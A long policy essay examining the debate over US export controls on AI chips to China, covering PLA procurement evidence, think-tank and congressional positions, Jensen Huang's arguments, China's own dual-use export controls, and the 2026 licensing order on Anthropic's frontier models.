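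This history doesn't fit finished chips very well, because buying a chip teaches a company much less about how to make one than a joint venture would. American Compass objects to direct sales for a different reason. It argues that imported chips act as a "bridge" that keeps Chinese AI companies competitive until Chinese chips are good enough. The history is a better argument against selling chipmaking machines, which Chinese factories can use to build up their own production.

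Smith and Burack reject the claim by Nvidia's defenders that chip sales would keep China dependent on American technology. They say China has spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014 and has already told its companies not to buy some of Nvidia's weaker chips. They think Xi is heading for a technological "divorce" whatever Washington decides.

American Compass also counts faster economic progress in China as a harm in itself. Kendler disputed Beijing's description of the controls as an economic measure, but that description fits American Compass's version of them rather well.

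Both think tanks add that Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip sent to China is one an American company can't have. This may well be true, but it would equally justify refusing to sell to Japan.

### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their requests for bids. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick then used procurement documents to look specifically at American computing.

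They found requests for the chips themselves. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. Two months later another request was for a server with the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In 2024 a unit looking for supercomputer time required a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

McFaul and Bresnick also found requests for Chinese models, many of them trained on American chips. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, analyze flight paths and compare images, and another document described DeepSeek software to control a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training range that would use DeepSeek and other models for "intelligent attack".

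Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed a larger set of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from the data company WireScreen and traced 374 organisations and firms involved in the buying. He concluded that the controls had caused "friction and shortages" without stopping military access. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports from the same data that PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, with nearly half of the requests for the A100 or A800. The buyers came from "nearly every branch" of the armed forces, including units that simulate nuclear explosions, according to a New York Times account that Tom's Hardware summarised in *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*.

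All three accounts rest on the WireScreen records, so they don't confirm one another. The count begins in 2019, three years before the first chip controls, and a request for bids doesn't prove that anything arrived. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't tell from their own documents how many American chips the PLA uses, and that many of the documents require domestic technology. Equipment bought under that requirement may still contain American processors, because Costello found that sellers often hid them inside servers labelled as domestic.

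The quantities in McFaul and Bresnick's examples are also small. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers, enough to run a medium-sized model but far too few to train a frontier one. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) notes that many PLA requests involve small sums and short deadlines, and he thinks the army is running cheap tests to see what works. He also says several military uses of AI, especially in computer vision, don't necessarily need advanced chips.

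Bresnick saw no sign that American companies were supplying the PLA, but thought third-party distributors probably were. A month later, according to CSET's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026), The Wire China reported that Nvidia's network of partners in China had supplied organisations linked to the military.

Official testimony adds less. In February 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, the nominee to lead the National Security Agency, whether China was seeking chips that could speed up its work on AI weapons. He agreed that it was doing so "aggressively", but gave no evidence in the written answers published in the Senate Banking Committee's *In Responses to Warren, Trump CYBERCOM and NSA Nominee Warns About China* (2026). When she asked whether Chinese access to the H200 made the United States more vulnerable, he replied that it was important to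 keep pace with industry. MeriTalk reported that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told lawmakers that selling Nvidia's chips would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization". Both men may have seen classified evidence, but no one else can check it from their public statements.

The records make it hard to believe Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, when he says that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, because at least some of its units keep asking for them. The records don't show what share of the chips sold to China supports the army. The House Select Committee on China cites reports that more than 400,000 H200s could go to the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The direct military requests that researchers have detailed are tiny by comparison. American Compass's claim therefore depends mostly on the indirect route, in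 which commercial companies train models and the army adopts them. The evidence for that route is good, but nobody has measured how much stronger those models make the army.

### How far each would go

Smith and Burack's article makes the most limited recommendation, only that the United States restrict China's access to American computing resources. They say the controls were meant to prolong an American lead during a critical period in AI, not to work indefinitely.

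The Select Committee would extend controls much further into the supply chain. In its April 2026 report, the committee asks for countrywide controls on the chipmaking tools China can't make for itself, a ban on servicing controlled tools at advanced Chinese factories, and licences for cloud access to controlled chips. It blames the "small yard, high fence" policy for leaving most Chinese factories free to buy slightly older machines. The Dutch company ASML sells deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and China's share of those sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

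Yet Moolenaar has also proposed letting China buy some AI chips. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025) describes a limit that would rise over time. American companies could sell chips slightly better than the best China can mass-produce, while China's total compute would stay at or below 10 percent of the American total. One aim was to keep China dependent on American technology, which Smith and Burack call "fanciful". The plan is also hard to reconcile with Moolenaar's later claim that chip sales to civilian buyers will inevitably lead to military use.

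Moolenaar's other proposals go beyond AI. In June 2026 he co-sponsored a bill to ban Chinese lidar, the laser sensors that help vehicles detect objects, from American vehicles, according to the House Select Committee on China. At a September hearing on import controls, he called China's restrictions on rare-earth exports "an economic declaration of war", in a statement the committee published. Meanwhile, his own committee was urging Washington to make fuller use of its control over chipmaking tools.

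American Compass goes furthest. *A Hard Break from China* would prohibit most investment in both directions, ban joint ventures and remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. It would also limit Chinese students' access to graduate programmes in sensitive fields and end China's most-favoured-nation status, which gives it the same low tariffs as most American trading partners. In a 2026 letter to President Trump published by American Compass, Cass wrote that any Chinese direct investment in the United States was against the national interest.

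China's army isn't the main reason for this programme. The 2023 paper argues that China's economic influence would remain deeply corrosive to American liberty and prosperity "even were China to disarm tomorrow". For example, the National Basketball Association kept quiet about Chinese abuses to protect its business in China.

### Does the reasoning stop anywhere?

The obvious objection is that the same argument applies to almost any product. A Chinese aircraft maker is subject to the same security laws as a Chinese AI company, and military-civil fusion covers aviation as well as computing. American jet engines support an industry whose state-owned suppliers also build military aircraft, so American Compass's reasoning about chips implies that the United States should stop selling China engines too. Even soybeans help China a little, because cheap animal feed leaves it with more to spend on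 other things. Lighthizer (2023), in *The United States Needs to Strategically Decouple from China*, told the Select Committee that China's "entire economic system" centres on increasing its power in the world. If that is right, it's hard to name a sale to China that doesn't help an adversary.

Bateman's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, a Carnegie Endowment report, raises in its opening pages the question of whether the United States would cut 15 percent or 85 percent of its technological ties with China, and which technologies would be included. An admirer of the report wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2022) that as calls for a hard break grew louder, fewer people were willing to say or even ask "where it all ends".

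The Select Committee has a partial answer in the SCALE Act, Moolenaar's bill to tie export limits on AI chips to what China can produce itself. If Chinese factories already make large quantities of a comparable product, an American sale adds little to the army's strength. The same principle would allow sales of soybeans and steel. But it is very close to Sullivan's question about immediate substitutes, and it doesn't follow from calling China an adversary. It would also restrict jet engines, which Chinese manufacturers have struggled to match, unless officials also considered how much an engine adds to military power. So even after identifying China as an adversary, the committee needs something like Sullivan's tests to decide which goods to withhold.

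American Compass accepts more of the objection. It wants to separate the American and Chinese economies and admits that nearly every step would fail a conventional cost-benefit analysis. In its 2024 work on tariffs, it also expects "inevitable retaliation from China". But it doesn't want to end trade. It thinks basic trade in goods and services can still benefit both countries if that trade is balanced, the American market is protected from Chinese subsidies, and critical supply chains are outside Beijing's control.

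American grain sales during the Cold War offer some support for a limit of this kind, although, as American Compass says, neither side seriously considered economic integration at the time.

The condition that trade be balanced is demanding, though. If American exports to China stayed at their 2025 level, balancing trade in goods would mean cutting imports by about two thirds.

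## The case that the controls turn China into an enemy

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also calls China an adversary, yet he wants the United States to sell it AI chips. He argued for this in April 2026 in Patel's *Jensen Huang*, an episode of the podcast on which Amodei had defended the controls two months earlier. Huang thinks the controls deprive American companies of a market and make a dangerous country more dangerous. The Chinese government opposes the controls for largely different reasons, and its officials call them an abuse of power.

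### Huang's argument

Patel began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a few days earlier but not released to the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and browsers, one of them 27 years old. Patel asked whether American security would be at risk if China had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

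Huang answered that China already had enough chips for that, as well as abundant energy and half the world's AI researchers, and asked how to make the world safe given those facts. "Victimizing them, turning them into an enemy, likely isn't the best answer," he said, and immediately added, "They are an adversary." The two remarks are consistent if "adversary" means less than "enemy", but Huang soon blurred that distinction by blaming the lack of contact between American and Chinese researchers on America's "current attitude about China as an adversary".

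Huang proposed that American and Chinese researchers talk to each other and that both sides try to agree on what AI should not be used for, but he gave far more time to a commercial argument. He describes the AI industry as a cake with five layers, with energy at the bottom and applications at the top, and he wants American companies to win every layer, including chips. By his count, half of the world's AI developers are in China, and many of them write software for Nvidia's processors using CUDA, the company's programming platform. He argues that if they can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will write for Huawei's instead.

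Chinese developers also release many of the best open models. If those models ran best on Chinese hardware, developers in India, the Middle East and Africa who adopted them would have a reason to buy Chinese chips. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

Huang said the United States should always have the best chips, have the most of them and get them first, so he isn't asking for unlimited sales. He said Nvidia already gives American AI companies the first chance to buy. The January 2026 rule comes fairly close to his position, because it treats the older H200 more leniently than Nvidia's newest processors. Huang and Sullivan both want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about whether refusing to sell is a good way to do it.

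### Patel's objections

Patel said he hadn't made up his mind about selling chips to China and was playing devil's advocate. He first argued that, by some estimates, China can produce about a tenth of America's computing power, so American companies reach dangerous abilities first and can give others a few weeks to repair their software. Chips also limit how many copies an attacker can run, and a million AI hackers are worse than a thousand. Huang agreed that the United States should be first and have more, but said Patel's argument worked only if China had no compute at all. The argument holds even if China has some, because, as Patel said later, any additional compute helps to train a better model. Huang replied that any additional sale helps American industry, which may be true but doesn't address the security concern.

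Patel then asked why a model built on Huawei's chips would stay on them, given that Anthropic already runs Claude on processors from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang said that moving a model takes a lot of work and that most users want something that runs well from the start. Patel replied that Tesla's and Apple's success in China hadn't stopped Chinese companies from making excellent electric cars and phones. Huang answered that a driver can change brands from one day to the next, while software makers have stuck with the same few processor designs for decades. These are his best answers in the interview, but they are about whether Nvidia can keep its customers.

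The most important exchange was about what American hardware would do for American security. Patel asked Huang to suppose that a Chinese company builds the next Mythos first, on Nvidia's chips. "It's not good," Huang said. "So let's not let it happen." Patel asked how using American technology would stop the company from launching cyberattacks. "There's no guarantee either way," Huang replied, and asked why one layer of the industry should lose a market for the benefit of another. But a model's ability to break into a network doesn't depend on who made the chips, and Huang had no answer to Patel's objection.

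When Patel compared compute to enriched uranium, Huang called it a lousy analogy and again said that dialogue was needed. He also said the same logic would apply to ordinary memory chips and electricity.

Patel next pointed out that Huang seemed to contradict himself by saying both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were better and that China would do the same things without them. Huang replied that people use what they have when nothing better is available. That explains how Nvidia could win the market if Washington allowed it to compete. But if Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips because they can do more with them, selling them the chips makes them more capable. Huang first said "better" meant easier to program, then accepted the point: "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

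Near the end, Patel asked Huang whether selling had a potential downside, leaving aside the benefits. Huang instead described the downside of not selling. He did answer Patel's last objection, that foreign customers were unlikely to choose chips from Chinese factories several generations behind Nvidia's suppliers. Huang said that Nvidia's Blackwell generation was 50 times better than the one before it, while the transistors had improved by only about 75 percent. Most of the gain came from design and software, which Chinese engineers can also improve.

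Huang therefore answered the objections about markets reasonably well and those about security poorly. He began by claiming that refusing to sell chips makes China more hostile, but he gave no evidence for this in the interview.

### What Nvidia stands to gain

Huang said the policy gives up the Chinese market for "the benefit of one company", apparently meaning Anthropic. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, a response to the interview, went through each layer of the AI industry as Huang divides it and found that only Nvidia and its American rival AMD gain commercially from AI chip exports to China. American companies that build or rent out models would face better-equipped competitors.

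Senators dwelt on Nvidia's motives at a hearing on 3 December 2026. Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang, the company's CEO, of spending years increasing profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang testified that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also told the senators that America must win the global AI race (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). Huang's warning about making an enemy is less persuasive when most of his case is about beating China, although he could want America to win and still want to talk to China.

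The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, takes a narrower position. Its spring 2025 paper *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* supported keeping advanced chips from the Chinese military but called losing the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Chipmakers fund each new generation of chips with sales of the last, and ITIF thinks the American market alone is too small for that. It also complains that the government restricted Nvidia's H20 even though Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the rules. Nvidia put the cost of that restriction at $5.5 billion.

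ITIF's main evidence that the controls backfire is Huawei. In 2019 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China and by 2022 had a slightly better version. Analysts expected the next one to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the price. The controls probably pushed Huawei to do this sooner. But the Chinese government was paying for a domestic chip industry long before October 2022, and ITIF mentions large state investment funds from 2014 and 2019.

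ITIF is less convincing on the H20, which it describes as comparable to the H100. The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance, though its memory is faster. If the two chips were comparable, that would be a good reason to restrict the H20.

ITIF doesn't explain how to sell to China's companies without supplying its military. This is hard to do, because Costello's procurement records show that hundreds of firms and organisations took part in the military's purchases. ITIF would also keep the controls on chipmaking machines, since "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." This may be sensible, but it isn't friendlier to China, because a government that sells finished chips and withholds the machines for making them is trying to keep its customer dependent.

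### Cooperation without chip sales

Some scientists who don't sell chips also want the two countries to work together on AI. In March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, and Andrew Yao, who is Chinese, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, joined other researchers at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. They proposed limits on what developers should build, including that no AI system should be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own. This is close to the agreement Huang wants, but the researchers were concerned with how AI systems behave rather than who may buy chips.

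The best argument for cooperation starts from the security dilemma: a government can rarely be sure what another government means to do with a new capability, so it has to prepare for the worst. American supporters of the controls say they want time to strengthen defences. A Chinese general can't check this, and knows that the United States could use that time to prepare an attack. China might respond by spending more on AI and testing its systems less. American officials would see the faster programme as proof that they were right, and tighten the controls again. Both countries would end up in more danger, even though each step was reasonable for the government that took it.

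Both countries would be better off if both showed restraint than if they ran such a race. They also share some risks unrelated to their rivalry. A criminal group with a stolen model could attack Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones, and a developer that loses control of a system could harm people in both countries. Governments that talk regularly can warn each other about such incidents and are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

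Amodei uses the same fear of a race to support the controls, because he hopes a clear American lead would let the United States slow down. Someone who favours cooperation can reply that a lead won't ease the race if China responds by speeding up. Neither argument settles how Chinese leaders would respond.

ChinaTalk calls Huang's faith in dialogue "willfully naïve". It says that President Obama tried to agree on hacking limits with Xi Jinping, and that the truce lasted about three months. Since then, American investigators have caught Chinese hackers inside power grids, water utilities, ports and pipelines. The example fits only loosely, because the two presidents' 2015 agreement covered the theft of trade secrets and didn't forbid military hacking. But it does show that any promise about AI would need to be checked, and it is very hard to see from outside what a government is doing with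 a model.

Talks don't require chip sales. During the Cold War, the United States negotiated nuclear arms limits with the Soviet Union while it and its allies restricted exports of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc. In November 2024, two years after the first chip rule, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But China had suspended arms control talks that July to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing could also end useful talks over a restriction it resents enough, though the chip controls had not ended the arms control talks.

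### What the Chinese government objects to

The US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and two Chinese ministries responded the next day. *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The US government thought there was a high risk of chips reaching China illegally through those countries.

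Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that the United States had repeatedly stretched the idea of national security too far and was unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries. He called this economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of one country's law to people and deals outside its borders. The Commerce Ministry also accused Washington of interfering in normal business between Chinese and foreign companies. It threatened countermeasures but asked for more consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

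The complaint about third countries is the easiest to understand, since a Malaysian data centre and its Chinese customer are both foreign.

The complaint about national security is harder to assess, because neither spokesperson explained where a legitimate security concern ends. Nor did they respond to the American claim that the chips strengthen China's army. The Commerce Ministry had made much the same protest in June, calling the controls discriminatory, as Xinhua reported in *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). In their reported remarks, the November spokespeople accused the United States of breaking trade rules and going back on what the two presidents had agreed, but neither called it an enemy.

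### China's own controls

China has a dual-use export law of its own. Under China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)* (2020), an English text of the statute, the government may control civilian goods that also "contribute to an increase in military potential". It may ban exports of such goods to a particular country, and it may take countermeasures against any country that abuses export controls to China's harm. The State Council, China's cabinet, added detailed rules in 2024, which CSET translated as *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026). The Chinese and American systems have a great deal in common:

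| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military test | Would the item add significantly to another country's military potential? | Does the item have military uses or help to raise military potential? |
| Countries | Country groups with different licence rules | Risk levels for each destination |
| Named buyers | Entity List | Control list, and a watch list for buyers whose end use officials can't verify |
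| Goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | Officials may control foreign goods that contain Chinese items or that companies made with Chinese technology |

The Chinese rules also limit the United States' ability to check how a Chinese customer uses its chips. Any person or company in China must report a foreign government's request for an export control inspection, and may not accept it without the Commerce Ministry's consent, even to prove that its chips are in civilian use. Yet China can put foreign buyers on its watch list if they fail to cooperate with its own checks.

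China has used these powers against Japan. In January 2026 it banned all dual-use exports that would go to Japanese military users or otherwise strengthen Japan's armed forces, according to Crowell & Moring's *China Announces New Export Controls Targeting Japan* (2026). The ban also applies to people outside China who pass on Chinese goods, according to GvW's *China Bans Exports of Dual-Use Items to Japanese Military* (2026). In February China's Commerce Ministry barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations, including a Mitsubishi shipbuilder (MOFCOM, 2026). It put another 20, including the carmaker Subaru, on the watch list because it couldn't verify what they did with Chinese goods. In June it barred exports to 20 more organisations and added another 20 to the watch list.

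The ministry defended these steps much as Sullivan defended the "small yard". In its June statement, MOFCOM (2026) said the measures covered only dual-use items and a small number of Japanese organisations, and would not affect normal trade. CTILS's *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities* (2026), written by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explained that many companies on the watch list were civilian but presented a "military-civil fusion" risk, since engine technology for cars can also serve military vehicles. American officials make the same argument about Chinese companies.

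China therefore can't object in principle to controlling dual-use goods, distrusting civilian buyers or reaching into other countries, because it does all three itself. Its best remaining objection is that the American controls are too broad. China's ban on exports to Japan applies only when there is a military user or a military benefit, while the chip controls cover every buyer in China. But in 2024 China retaliated against American controls by generally prohibiting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, whoever the buyer was.

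### Meant, received or caused

People who call the chip controls hostile may mean that Washington intends to harm China, that the Chinese government sees the controls as an attack, or that the controls make China behave more aggressively. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true without the others.

The claim about intent depends on what officials want to achieve. China's controls on Japan are a useful comparison because their supporters are frank about the purpose. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, told China Daily (2026) that they were meant to weaken Japan's military capabilities and warn it that harming China's core interests would have consequences. These aims are military and punitive, and American motives are mixed as well. Kendler denied wanting to hold back China's growth, but Sullivan had spoken of imposing costs on adversaries, and American Compass openly counts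 faster Chinese growth as a harm.

A government can also see an export control as hostile when the government imposing it doesn't mean it that way. Japan called China's June measures "unacceptable and deeply regrettable" and demanded their withdrawal, according to RTHK's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026). It clearly didn't accept China's assurances that they were a narrow precaution. If an American ally sees a threat despite such assurances, American officials should expect Chinese leaders to see one in American controls too. But official protests are weak evidence of what leaders think, since any government that wants a restriction lifted will complain about it.

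Huang's argument depends on the claim that the controls cause China to become an enemy. This is the hardest claim to support, because it requires a comparison with how China would have behaved if the United States had kept selling chips. China's military build-up, cyber-espionage and drive for chip self-sufficiency all began before October 2022, so the controls can't have started them, though they may have intensified them. Huang also said the controls had accelerated China's chip industry, but making more of its own chips makes China a stronger competitor, not necessarily an enemy.

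A little arithmetic shows how much extra hostility it would take for the controls to backfire. Suppose the danger from China's AI is its capability multiplied by the chance that China uses it to attack. If the controls reduce the capability by a fraction x and raise the chance of attack by a fraction y, they lower the danger only when:

(1 − x) × (1 + y) < 1, or y < x / (1 − x)

If the controls halve China's capability, the chance of an attack would have to double before they did more harm than good. If they reduce it by only a tenth, a rise of about 11 percent would be enough. Real dangers don't multiply this neatly, but the arithmetic shows why Huang's claim that China already has plenty of chips supports his warning, because if the controls achieve very little, even a little added hostility makes them a mistake.

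The same claim also makes the hostility less likely, because a country that has all the chips it needs loses little when someone refuses to sell it more. Huang could answer that people resent an insult even when it does them no harm, and that governments sometimes do too. So far the Chinese government has been more measured. One week after it threatened countermeasures over the remote access rule, it extended the suspension of its own mineral bans by two months, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). It did keep its ban on dual-use exports to the American military.

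## Does the argument depend on China's intentions?

The dual-use argument must include some claim about the buyer, or it would rule out selling frontier chips to Britain as well as to China. That claim can be weaker than "China is an enemy", and such weaker claims support quite different controls.

### Four claims about the buyer

The table runs from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Claim | Controls it would support | Countries affected |
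| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can verify how a foreign buyer uses the chips | Licences, security rules and perhaps caps | Every foreign country, including allies |
| The buyer is a rival, and a live dispute could lead to war | A ban on the few goods that add most to its military strength, and measures against resale | China and Russia; other countries only where resale is likely |
| Powerful AI is more dangerous under authoritarian rule | A ban on chips, and probably on AI models and surveillance technology too | China and Russia, but also Saudi Arabia and Vietnam |
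| The buyer is an enemy | A general embargo | Any state the government treats as an enemy |

The dispute with China is mainly about Taiwan. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, while American law commits the United States to supplying it with defensive weapons. Both armed forces therefore have to plan for a war that perhaps neither government wants. Someone can accept this without thinking that China's leaders are wicked or have decided to attack, and a Chinese general could say the same about the United States. If Beijing and Taipei settled the dispute, there would be less reason to plan for war, and the case for withholding chips would weaken even if the Communist Party still governed China.

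Amodei's claim about authoritarian rule would still hold after such a settlement, but it describes American policy poorly. The 2023 chip rule gave Saudi Arabia and Vietnam a presumption of approval, and neither is a democracy.

A government that refused to sell China anything because it considered China an enemy would not need the dual-use argument, since it would block chips regardless of their uses.

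### Putting a friend in China's place

If Japan ordered 100,000 frontier chips and refused to let anyone check how it used them, American officials might worry about theft or resale. They would hardly worry about the Japanese armed forces using the chips, since the United States already sells those forces fighter jets and cruise missiles. If Japan announced that it would use every chip to design better missiles, American officials would probably be pleased.

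So the difficulty of verifying how chips are used can't be the whole reason for refusing to sell them to China. It matters only if the seller would object to what an inspector might find. If Japan were the buyer, there would be no case for a ban, though there would still be a case for guarding data centres and tracking chips, since a stolen chip is as useful to a thief as a purchased one.

Kot (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in an Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*. Kot argues that if two countries' military interests align, whether one can tell the other's civilian and military uses apart is "moot", because they would gladly cooperate on weapons as well.

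China was once in that position. The United States embargoed all trade with China after it entered the Korean War, then began seeking it as a partner against the Soviet Union in 1971. By the 1980s, the United States openly aimed to strengthen China's economy and armed forces, and it supplied military technology through an official assistance programme. The Communist Party governed China throughout. An opponent of authoritarian AI can reply that no technology of the 1980s gave a dictatorship comparable power. Still, American policy changed mainly with the two countries' military interests. The Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1995 and 1996 China's shows of force near Taiwan made the island a serious military concern. The party's treatment of its own people also mattered, as the American response to the Tiananmen crackdown showed.

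The test also applies when the United States is the buyer. Kot cites research finding that American public and private institutions are more closely integrated in defence innovation than China's are, and notes that Chinese strategists have studied the American system since the late 1990s. A Chinese official who distrusted promises of civilian use could therefore refuse to sell the United States dual-use minerals for much the same reasons.

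The dual-use argument is therefore incomplete, but the missing premise can be fairly weak. It is enough that war between buyer and seller is possible, even if China has no settled intention of starting one.

### Two controls that restricted friends

The United States has also tried to limit friendly countries' access to advanced AI, which might suggest that capability alone is enough.

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 is the broadest example. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Biden administration sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, arms-embargoed countries faced a near-total restriction, and everyone else could import only a limited amount of computing power. The middle tier included Poland, a NATO member, and Israel. Both buy American F-35 fighters, so the United States wasn't limiting their computing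 power because it feared their armies.

The administration was more likely worried that chips would be diverted to other countries. Kot notes that countries in the middle tier had to guard against diversion to the bottom tier, and reads the rule as an attempt to draw them into a technology blockade of China. On that reading, the administration limited friendly countries because of what China might get through them, which would matter only if China were dangerous.

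The same worry motivated the November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. Morrison Foerster notes that it made an exception for qualifying buyers with American headquarters. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore be exempt when a Malaysian-owned one buying the same chips is not.

The other example concerned models instead of chips. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

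The reported trigger was technical. Researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Anthropic called the weakness minor and common to other models. It also mentions speculation that the government was singling the company out, since the Department of War had labelled it a supply chain risk in February.

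This control came closer than any other American one to resting on capability alone, because it applied to a Canadian bank and a Chinese spy agency alike. But its legal reasoning still referred to China. Mayer Brown says the letter relied on two powers. The first lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and requires no claim about any country. The second applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for that risk but said that using it to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner was unprecedented.

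China may also have been part of the motive. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a report, from a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

The order also did not cover Americans, although an American criminal could do as much damage with an unguarded model as a foreign criminal could. This omission may reflect the Commerce Department's powers more than its beliefs. Just Security suggests that without broader safety regulation, the department may have had only one-off private orders available.

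On 26 June the government let a limited set of vetted users access Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski add that Fable returned to international users with tighter guardrails. The company dealt with the officials' concerns and no foreign government had to change its behaviour, which is how a control based on capability ought to end.

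Friendly countries still reacted badly to the episode. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, President Macron of France warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Sakana, a Japanese AI laboratory, advertised a new model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls", Lawfare reports. Neither country had been accused of anything, so a control can damage trust even without an accusation.

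### What the arms embargo explains

The current chip rules don't treat all foreigners alike, because they still depend on the group of countries under a US arms embargo. The Commerce Department also used that group in November 2026 to decide which companies' rented computing needs a licence. Supporters of the controls can therefore make the modest argument that the United States already refuses to sell weapons to China's army, so it also refuses to sell chips that would help that army a great deal. The same reasoning applies to Haiti, and it doesn't require calling either country an enemy.

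But the embargo can't explain the controls by itself, because it dates from 1989 and American officials tried to keep civilian technology flowing for most of the time since. Under a 1996 rule, Chinese civilian buyers could import computers of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000 million. In 2007 the Commerce Department confirmed that its general policy was to approve exports for civilian use and deny those that would contribute directly and significantly to China's military strength. Kot cites an estimate that $22.6 billion of American exports to China in 2020 involved controlled dual-use technology, and that 97.9 percent of those exports were shipped without a licence.

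The technology controls became strict because AI became more important to armies and officials lost confidence that they could separate China's army from its companies. The embargo doesn't explain the change, since it was already in force when the controls were loose.

### When nobody can tell what the other side intends

That loss of confidence suggests another defence of the controls, based on uncertainty about China's intentions. Kot builds on the security dilemma, the same spiral of precautions that supporters of cooperation fear. The dilemma is usually about uncertainty over weapons, because many defensive preparations would also be useful in an attack.

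Dual-use technology adds another uncertainty, because American officials have to ask whether the chips will reach China's army at all before they can ask whether the army would use AI to defend or attack. Kot calls the ease of telling civilian from military use "dual-use distinguishability" and argues that it depends on the country as well as the technology, while most earlier writers treated it as a property of the technology. An outsider can learn less from knowing that a buyer is nominally civilian when private companies find it harder to refuse the state and when civilian and military industries are more closely linked.

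Kot writes that China looked fairly easy to read in the 1990s, when it was privatising small state companies and giving managers more freedom. American officials also wanted to believe that trade would make China more liberal, and they probably overestimated how separate companies were from the state. Under Xi Jinping, civil-military fusion and tighter party control of business made China harder to read. Officials first responded by adding more companies to the Entity List, where the number of Chinese names listed for supporting the military rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. In October 2022 they also imposed restrictions on the whole country. Kot quotes two export control experts who said the government now saw China's ability to make advanced chips as a risk "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use".

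Kot notes that scholars disagree about whether to call the export controls defensive, because they protect an American asset, or offensive, because they hold back another country's industry.

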